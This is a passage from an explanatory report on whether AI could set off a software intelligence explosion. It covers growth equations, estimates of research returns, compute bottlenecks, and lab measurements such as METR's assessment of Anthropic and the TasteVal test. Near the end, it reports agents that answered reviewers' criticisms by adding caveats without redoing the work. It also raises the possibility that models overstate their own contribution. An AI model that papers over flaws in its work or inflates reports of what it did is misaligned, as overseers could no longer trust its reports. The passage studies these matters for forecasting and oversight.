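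Ord finds it more plausible that progress would start as an exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time stops falling, progress would continue at a steady but much higher exponential rate and eventually level off near some limit.

This is only mildly reassuring. AI research that ran ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year, without an asymptote or further acceleration. A floor on generation time would guarantee people some time to examine each system before its successor arrived, but each successor could be a much bigger step.

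### What early data can and can't reveal

If a measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure stays finite forever, even though it looks as if it is approaching an asymptote. The integral runs over all future levels of ability, so a fast stretch later can outweigh a slow one now, and vice versa. Ord concludes that measured returns above 1 are only weak evidence for an explosion without a strong assumption about the shape of the curve. He suggests requiring the leading labs to report their generation times.

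The choice of measure can also mislead. If an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes on a type of task until it makes none, its average time between mistakes goes to infinity, while its reliability only rises to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, could similarly become infinite for a system that still couldn't learn on the job or had no original ideas.

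The growth equation has a related limitation, which is that its A stands for efficiency, so the amount of AI labour explodes without any worker becoming more intelligent. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

In principle, you can easily estimate r from past data by dividing the rate at which software in a field has improved by the rate at which research effort has grown. Across many kinds of algorithm, for instance, the median improvement was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise taking it with "an especially large grain of salt".

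Their other figures come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Chess programs may not resemble language models |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | Mostly does not use neural networks |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Measures the cost of training systems, not of running them |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 | Measures how much data systems need, not how much computation |
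| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | Mostly do not use neural networks |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they rest on little data. Outside chess, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so its statistical method had a single data point for each. It also used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research effort. For image recognition, the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4.

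Chess has the best data because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test every proposed change and record how much it helps. The estimate of r for chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it is slightly below the threshold of 1 but could plausibly be above it. Epoch AI gives this result the most weight. Software still looks unusually favourable compared with the American economy as a whole, for which estimates of r are around 0.3.

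Eth and Davidson then adjust for what the efficiency figures miss. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools, might double r, and new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess for r becomes 1 to 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments, so they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed once AI can do all the research and that nobody steps in to stop it.

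A few months later, Davidson and Houlden went through the adjustments one at a time. They raised the estimate of r for image recognition from 1.4 to about 4 to account for new capabilities and later training techniques, then lowered it to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. One of the reductions uses an OpenAI study, which found that the efficiency of image recognition at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI had found a doubling every nine months. That correction alone would reduce the original 1.4 to about 0.8.

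More recent work gives slightly more support for an explosion. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models with ranges that extend both below and above 1, and criticises the data on research effort and results.

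These sources are not fully independent, because Davidson co-authored three of them and the two estimates from 2025 rest largely on the same Epoch AI figures. Together, they make an r above 1 quite plausible for AI software, perhaps slightly more likely than not. They can't settle whether r is above 1, because in the worked example raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 turns an explosion into a fizzle.

The value of r must fall to zero as software approaches the best possible on the available hardware. Davidson and Houlden's model includes this decline. At least three years of AI progress at the recent pace happened within one year in about 60% of their simulations, and at least ten years of progress happened within one year in only about 20%.

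### Three feedback loops

The discussion so far has assumed that the chips stay fixed. AI could also help design chips and make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats chip design and chip production as separate feedback loops. Its rough estimates don't account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. In the table, "effective compute" is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

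| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | Months to train a model | About 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and print the chips | About 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

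The loops that involve hardware have better returns. In the past, each doubling of research on computer hardware produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Progress in this loop could accelerate even if the true figure for thinking alone were much lower. Chip production can reach returns of about 1 with almost no innovation, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Any improvement in the robots' design would raise returns further, unless scarcer raw materials cancelled out the gain.

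The chip production loop is therefore the most likely to accelerate, but it is also the slowest. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to come first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data on how their own staff do it. Designing chips depends more on specialised knowledge that engineers pass to one another, and making them requires advanced robots.

The loops also reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three. So an r below 1 for software would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Progress might start at roughly the pace of the early 2020s and speed up over years as AI spread through the chip industry. Or a software explosion might produce a thousand-fold gain, stall, and resume once new factories opened. In their fastest scenario,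 software improves a million-fold or more within months and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so progress never noticeably pauses.

People outside the companies would be more likely to notice the slower versions, since a large number of new chip factories would be hard to hide. A software explosion could happen inside one company, on chips it already owned. As Eth and Davidson point out, most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware, which would reveal little about an explosion that needed no new hardware.

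## What could hold the feedback back

The condition that r must be above 1 assumes that research labour is all of one kind, so that doubling the number of AI researchers always doubles research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research instead needs several inputs that can't freely replace one another, a single number may not determine whether research accelerates.

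### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli models AI research as a range of tasks, where extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another. Progress feeds back into research through capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of computing on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency.

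When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu). As before, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. A software intelligence explosion then has two conditions:

- **Efficiency:** λη > β. The supply of AI labour must grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.
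- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β. The work that only people can do must shrink fast enough that it doesn't hold up the rest.

Here σ (sigma) measures how well one task can substitute for another. When σ is 0, research requires every task in fixed proportions. The closer σ is to 1, the easier it is to meet the capability condition.

Dividing each left side by its right side gives the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β). Both must be above 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines how progress accelerates or slows. The efficiency returns are r from the growth equation, applied to the cost of running AI.

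Efficiency can't replace capability. If AI labour became unlimited but AI could do only half the tasks, people could concentrate on the other half, but they would still limit research. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, research could never exceed about six times what the people could do alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Unless the share of tasks AI can do keeps growing, progress will reach a ceiling however much AI labour is available.

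Making AI more capable can't replace making it more efficient either. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and its chips can run AI labour equal to another 100. The lab's total labour is then equal to at most 200 researchers, even if AI learns to do nearly every task, because each new ability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

### How close the conditions are

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while the staff of the leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubles slightly more than once for each doubling of research effort.

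Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and combines it with data on how long such tasks take people. From these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
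| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each with different values for six uncertain inputs. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

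The capability estimate is less comfortable than it looks because it relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took more than one hour would lower the central estimate to about 1.4. The median of the simulations, 2.01, is also less favourable than the central estimate.

Efficiency is the larger problem. Learning its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of this rate differ widely. Prices for running openly available models suggest that better algorithms make AI about 3.2 times as efficient each year, but an estimate that counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale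 gives a gain of about 9% a year.

The model includes computing power only for running AI workers, not for training new systems or running experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. Two other simplifications may make it look harder. In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so AI never fully automates research. And if AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency.

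### Scarce computing power for experiments

AI researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they have tried it, and trying it takes chips. If a lab suddenly had a million AI researchers and no new chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

How much this would slow the lab depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. A fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on the speed of research if the elasticity is below 1, which makes the two complements, but not if it is above 1, which makes them substitutes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceilings using a standard economic formula, assuming that labour and computing power start out equally important.

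| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up from unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

Epoch AI has argued that an elasticity of about 0.7, the figure for American manufacturing, would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, replies that factories are a poor guide. Economists usually see the ratio of labour to equipment change by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The economists' figures also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And an AI lab can learn a lot from small models, whereas a washing machine factory can't test its ideas on tiny washing machines. Forethought considers a maximum speed-up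 below 10 implausible and puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1, but it bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour at AI labs. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs respond by buying far more computing per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour could replace computing quite easily.

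Whitfill and Wu then made one change, assuming that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so a lab needs a certain number of experiments near that scale. These experiments have become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

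The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments and other research took 90% of the computing and final training runs only 10%. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio has changed much over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

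### Whether experiments must keep growing

As software becomes more efficient, each experiment at a given level of ability needs less computing power. If this lets the number of experiments grow as fast as the number of AI workers, research effort doubles each time the workforce does, even if labour can't replace computing at all. The condition for an explosion then goes back to r > 1.

More efficient software doesn't let a lab run more experiments on the same chips if those experiments must be near the size of the largest training runs. The software makes the largest runs more powerful too, so a near-frontier experiment still takes the same share of the lab's chips. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing for a decade. This made near-frontier experiments scarcer, yet algorithms kept improving.

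This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence that labs could do without growing computing power. Some of the best algorithms work well only at large scale. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, AI ability equals training computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or training computing power, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then help only until their quality matches the available computing power. If past progress worked partly like this, much of the apparent progress in algorithms was useful only with more chips, and past estimates of r are too high for a lab with a fixed number of chips.

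Labs may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they were looking for them. A lab limited to its existing chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do, but nobody knows how much it would find.

AI systems waste some of their chip time today. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents research tasks on simulated chips and found that only 52% of the chip time went into work the answer needed. Another 22% went into unnecessary work, and the chips were idle for the rest. A program that managed the agents' work removed more than 80% of the extra time. But removing all the waste would not quite double the useful work, and a lab can do that only once.

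Better judgement about which experiments to run could get more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (2026) tests this judgement in AI systems by giving them 40 hours of chip time and letting them choose the experiments. A separate coding agent carries out the experiments, and the main challenge is to use the chip time well.

Agents without good research judgement may gain little from better chips. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research tasks on faster chips and found no consistent improvement, because the agents designed their experiments poorly. A shortage of chips would matter more once agents could design better experiments.

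An elasticity of 1 lies between the two extreme estimates. At that value, a fixed supply of chips slows research without capping it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI, works through this case. Computing accounts for roughly two-thirds of research spending, so doubling labour alone has only a third of the effect of doubling both. This divides the returns by three, which lowers all of the paper's central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to below 1.

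Forethought still gives a 10–40% chance that software could produce a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. It expects a shortage of chips to matter mainly after AI labour has grown by several factors of ten. In the most pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the shortage would matter from the start. These views differ enough that r alone, estimated from years when labs kept buying chips, is weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped.

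### Long training runs and scarce data

Some research takes time even with plenty of chips. The growth equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so enough of them would produce almost any amount of progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many Alec Radfords couldn't produce infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

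Chan and colleagues suggest that a lab could get around long training runs by repeatedly improving one model after its main run. The lab could also make its existing model cheaper to run, which would immediately supply more AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop that can make progress accelerate even when better training methods alone would not.

Both methods have limits. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double the speed. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how far either repeated improvement or more efficient training could go, so the importance of long runs is still mostly a guess.

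Data could be another constraint. After 2028, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. This is less of a problem for AI research than for most fields, because an agent can change a training program, run it and learn from the result. But that works less well for skills such as coordinating dozens of projects. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI needs real-world experience to learn such skills. Davidson replies that money will overcome the shortage.

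### Ideas running out

The β term in the growth equation already allows for ideas getting harder to find. But β could rise, or AI could speed up only the kinds of research where few gains remain.

Labs have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of text it reads. Each of these works only once. AI is also better at improving things that it can test cheaply. If a training method has two steps that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total cost by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress accelerates and then stalls at the part that AI can't improve.

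METR found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns fell much more slowly.

The main reply is that AI can be improved in many ways, and an explosion needs only one of them to keep working. If small experiments stop helping, AI researchers might design better ones, build better tools around existing models or find a new approach. If one brilliant researcher can achieve more than any number of mediocre ones, making AI more intelligent could raise research effort by more than the equation assumes.

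These replies make an early stall less certain, but they can't remove the eventual limit. The important question is how much AI improves before reaching it. The NanoGPT result is weak evidence on that question because it covers only one small program and the agents of mid-2026.

### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues combine these forces into a test of whether progress is already sustaining itself. They multiply three quantities:

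1. How much software efficiency improves when research effort rises.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves.

Progress accelerates without more people or chips if the product of three effects is above 1: the effect of research on efficiency, of efficiency on capability, and of capability on research productivity. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The first two effects are estimated at 1 and 6.5, so the third must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive.

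They then estimate how much each point has actually added to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI to programmers was about zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That figure is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

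The margin between 9% and 15% is smaller than it looks, because the 9% is an average and recent points have probably added more than early ones. The 15% threshold also depends on the assumption that software efficiency doubles once for each doubling of research effort. If it doubled 1.9 times, as in Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, the threshold would fall to about 8%. On this calculation, AI can do much of the work of building better AI and still fall short of the threshold, but modest changes to uncertain numbers reverse that conclusion.

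### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data. They want experiments that change one thing at a time. A lab could randomly assign teams different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could test whether algorithms developed on small models still work on large ones. Researchers could retrain models with old and new data to measure how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better data. If a large share does, an intelligence explosion is less likely.

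The scaling test addresses the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If results from small models reliably carried over to large ones, a lab could keep learning without near-frontier experiments. But checking this at the largest scale requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies could do.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper step of asking a lab's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Labs could also publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI workers. There are almost no public figures for spending on AI workers, so outsiders can't tell how much research labour AI supplies.

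### A threshold that moves

In these models, the level of intelligence at which feedback begins to sustain itself varies, so the same AI can be past the threshold in one lab but not in another.

Suppose that research needs no experiments and that AI can do nearly all research tasks, so that a lab's total labour is its people plus its AI workers. If r is 1.2, as in the earlier example, research effort must rise by at least 0.83% for each 1% gain in efficiency. Only the AI labour grows with efficiency, so AI must supply at least 83% of the total, or at least five AI workers for each person.

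Suppose two labs have the same AI, and each has enough chips to run 4,000 AI researchers. The lab with 200 human researchers is past the threshold, because it needs only 1,000 AI researchers. The lab with 1,000 human researchers needs 5,000, so it isn't past the threshold, though it has more researchers in total and is probably making faster progress. It could cross by buying a quarter more chips, or by dismissing a little over 200 human researchers, which would slow its research at first but make it depend more on AI.

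If experiments matter, the threshold also depends on the supply of chips to run them. A lab might be past the threshold while chips are plentiful, then fall back below it as AI workers multiply and experiments become scarce. New chips could restart the acceleration, and a company can buy them with revenue from its AI. Under Tadepalli's conditions, whether acceleration lasts in the long run depends on the two returns and not on the size of the staff.

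A lab can also move towards the threshold by using its existing chips differently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Tests of those models' intelligence would not have revealed the change.

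## What measurements show about how near the threshold is

The direct test of the feedback threshold would be to hold a lab's staff and chips constant and see whether its progress still sped up. Nobody has done this. The available evidence is company statistics, one outside investigation of a lab, tests of what AI can do, and forecasts. Most of it concerns how much research AI can do, and very little concerns whether that research speeds up the next round of research.

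### Share, speed-up and returns

A research project might take 30 days: ten for writing code, ten for waiting on experiments, and ten for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI writes all the code instantly, the project takes 20 days, so the lab works 1.5 times as fast. People still make all the decisions, so the lab has not reached the automation threshold. It has passed the feedback threshold only if the next AI system, which will arrive sooner, shortens later projects enough to make up for improvements getting harder to find.

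| Measure | Threshold it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code or research that AI does | Automation | The remaining share may be the part that sets the pace |
| Speed-up of research | Policy, if a company's rules name a speed | A single speed-up looks the same as the start of an acceleration |
| Returns to research | Feedback | Past data come from years when labs kept adding chips and staff |
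| Tests of ability | Capability jump, and indirectly automation | Tests favour work that a program can score |

Estimating returns requires measurements of speed over time and a record of the staff and chips behind each one. Labs publish almost none of this data, though they publish plenty about the share of their code that AI writes.

### How much of the work AI does

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures quantity, not quality.

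The share of code written by AI has a different problem as a measure, because it is already close to 100%. Research could become ten times more automated while the share rose only from 90% to 99%. The current level also depends on how you count. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and a report by The Decoder covered the same Anthropic paper in June, but The Decoder's headline put the share at over 90%. The Next Web also reported that human review of the code had become the new constraint. The same thing happens in the 30-day project, where faster coding doesn't shorten the other 20 days.

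In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure something closer to research. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models. If models overstate their own contribution, the estimated level would be too high, but the overstatement would have to grow much larger in six months to explain the whole rise.

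*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of these data by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projected dates depend heavily on the curve. With a straight line through the February and August figures, Claude leads half the work by February 2027 and all of it about a year later. With a standard S-shaped curve through the same figures, it leads half by the end of October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder than the first.

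The percentage also depends on what is counted. The Decoder reported Anthropic's claim that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, which sounds much closer to full automation than 26% does. Both figures could be correct if a project involves hundreds of small decisions and a person makes the few that determine whether it succeeds.

A list of tasks would be more informative than a total because it would show which work is left. Epoch AI has published a first attempt, which divides an AI company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Its staff rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it, so the ratings are still opinions.

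In a case closer to one model building another, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, handling the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into a useful one. OpenAI advertised this as saving its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document describing the models and their risks, doesn't mention it. Post-training is only one stage of making a model, and Luna was not a successor to Sol.

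### How much faster the work goes

The simplest way to measure a speed-up is to ask the staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own employees, and concluded that the survey was weak evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low at the time.

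METR also objected that Anthropic had neglected the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. A company that watches only for the automation threshold could miss the feedback threshold.

A randomised experiment, in which some developers use AI and others don't, would normally be better than a survey. Such experiments have become hard to run, because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who still take part are probably the ones AI helps least.

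Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would be hard to convert into a figure for AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling AI progress would take a productivity boost roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a 40-fold speed-up in labour and is very sceptical of that figure. It guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and says that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold. Because these estimates range from five to 40, people who agree on how much faster the engineers work could still disagree about whether AI progress has doubled.

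### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR avoided much of this difficulty by measuring progress directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic made about two years' progress in one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

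The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged the figure to be about 2 for well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by one nearer 1.3 or 3.

If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, Anthropic's pace would have risen by about a fifth without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

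METR's result for models from all developers fits less well, with a speed-up of only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

Including recent unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

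Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

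An outsider would need these figures to estimate returns to research. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

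I would trust METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up more than I would trust the exact factor.

The same data could give a result of either 1.1 or 2.9. The assessment rules out faster growth in computing but doesn't hold computing fixed, so it can't show whether Anthropic's progress would accelerate on the chips it already has. It is clearer about the automation threshold. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

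### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known test of whether AI can work alone. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI system and finds the task length, measured in human time, at which the AI succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon means the AI has a 50% chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the AI itself takes.

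*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Between 2022 and 2025, the horizon grew eight- to tenfold every year. This growth is extremely fast but regular, and none of the yearly steps looks like a capability jump.

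The measure has since started to become unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on METR's own judgement calls. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time because a skilled person may have to spend days on each. Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns depends on this measure.

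### Whether AI can choose good experiments

*TasteVal* tests choosing experiments and interpreting the results, which are part of the work that people still do themselves. Its eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data and making models resist attacks. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, who built the test, recruited 24 experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to attempt the same tasks with the same coding agent and the same 40 hours on one chip. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

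If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and an AI system needs 20, the system is twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

*TasteVal* also shows that whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the measure. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, so newer models reach an expert's result much sooner. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts' results, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

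When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research, which uses thousands of chips at once, as on tasks that need only one chip.

The tasks also come with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts it was compared with could see their scores.

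None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. The models had one clear weakness in judgement. The best experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its gains were real.

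### Whether AI can do the whole project

*TasteVal* doesn't test whether AI can pick a problem worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn also think that most of the improvement so far has come from better tuning and from moderately difficult adaptations of known methods, and that it may slow if further gains need new ideas.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without a score to optimize. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

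The agents did all the engineering without help, and their opening ideas closely resembled the original authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided that the ideas had failed, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of redoing the work. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

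The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the study, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate on RSI, which could have influenced how they ran the study. The software around the model might also have caused the failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. They saw nearly all the same failures.

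Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the rejected papers, was also tested on *TasteVal* and was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, so the difference between the two results can't be explained by the newer model that did so well on *TasteVal*. The same model can be nearly as good as an expert at choosing experiments when there is a score to improve, but poor at research when it has to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

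How much this delays RSI depends on how much of AI research is scored work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to speed up narrow work such as making models cheaper to run, but they don't expect that to produce an explosion. They allow that open-ended research may not be essential. Clark thinks it mostly isn't. In his view, the field advances mainly by making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only occasionally needs an idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

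### What researchers expect

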